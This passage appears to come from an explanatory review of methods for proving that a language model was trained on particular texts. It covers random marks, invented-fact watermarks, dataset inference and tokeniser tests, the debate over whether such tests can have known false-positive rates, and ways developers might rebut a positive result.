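Deduplication is a more direct threat to random marks, because a mark must be identical in every document to be effective. A filter that deletes repeated strings of 50 tokens could remove a long mark completely. A shorter mark might escape that filter but would be harder to detect. Developers could also remove text that looks like gibberish.

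*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes using invented facts instead, written in ordinary language. A claimant might describe an imaginary place in several documents, choosing its attributes at random, and later ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot picks her attributes over the alternatives more often than expected by chance, the developer probably trained on her documents. These marks survived filtering better than random strings, and they can be checked using only the chatbot's answers. Hubble's results on reworded biographies also suggest that a model can retain such facts even when they are not repeated word for word. However, a publisher may be reluctant to put false statements in its articles.

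### What a claimant has to supply

| Test | Comparable texts | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Unused documents of the same kind and difficulty | Token probabilities | A close reference model |
| Dataset inference | Private texts from the same distribution | Token probabilities | Often 100 texts, sometimes 1,000 |
| Aggregated scores | Known non-members from the same source | Token probabilities | Known members to fit the formula |
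| Tokeniser test | Other websites like those in the corpus | The published vocabulary | A tokeniser trained on the model's own data |
| Random mark | None, since the unused marks serve this purpose | Token probabilities | Many marked documents, published before training |
| Invented facts | None, since the unused attributes serve this purpose | Answers to questions | False statements, published before training |

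For books and articles already published, finding comparable texts is usually the hardest requirement to meet. A court could order a developer to supply token probabilities, but it cannot produce a second archive that differs from the first only in being unpublished.

### Whether such tests can prove training

Zhang and colleagues object that no test on ordinary published data can have a known false-positive rate. To measure that rate, someone would have to train the same model many times without the disputed data and count how often the test was still positive, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial model.

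Testing one model on many other unseen texts does not measure the false-positive rate for a particular text. Suppose half of all models trained without a claimant's text would give it a low loss by chance, while all other unseen texts always receive a high loss. If she calibrated her test on those other texts, she would estimate a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for her text is 50%.

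Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts has further problems, because the finished article is usually more polished and its publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him "Leo Osborne". A model trained on encyclopedia articles and reviews, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability. Even with a randomly chosen name, the comparison would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

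Researchers can also compare texts from one source published just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This reduces differences in style and subject, but the developer may have last collected texts from that source years before the cutoff. Neither group would then be in the training data, and a negative result would not indicate whether the model was trained on older texts from the source.

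Puerto and colleagues reply that their results on fine-tuned models could serve as strong evidence in legal cases. Their experiments show that aggregation works when comparable non-members exist, but they obtained those non-members from a random split of the data. A claimant against a closed developer has no such split, so the objection still applies to most real disputes. However, it is an objection to claims of proof, and a large difference between well-matched collections can still be good evidence even if nobody can calculate an exact error rate for it.

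A narrower claim is also easier to defend. The Harry Potter example would not be a false positive if the claim were only that the developer trained on the novels or on material derived from them.

Zhang and colleagues accept random marks, watermarks built into the choice of words, and verbatim extraction of long passages as sound evidence that a model was trained on a text. Even a random mark does not show where the developer found the text, because another website may have copied it with the mark inside. A publisher could address this by giving each licensee a different mark.

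Developers might also try to rebut a positive result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can construct a false training log in which the model reaches its final state without the disputed item. Relying on a developer's own records is therefore risky unless someone else can verify them. The method concerns single data points. A random string that appeared in hundreds of documents would probably be much harder to explain away, since nothing else in the corpus would have trained the model to predict it.
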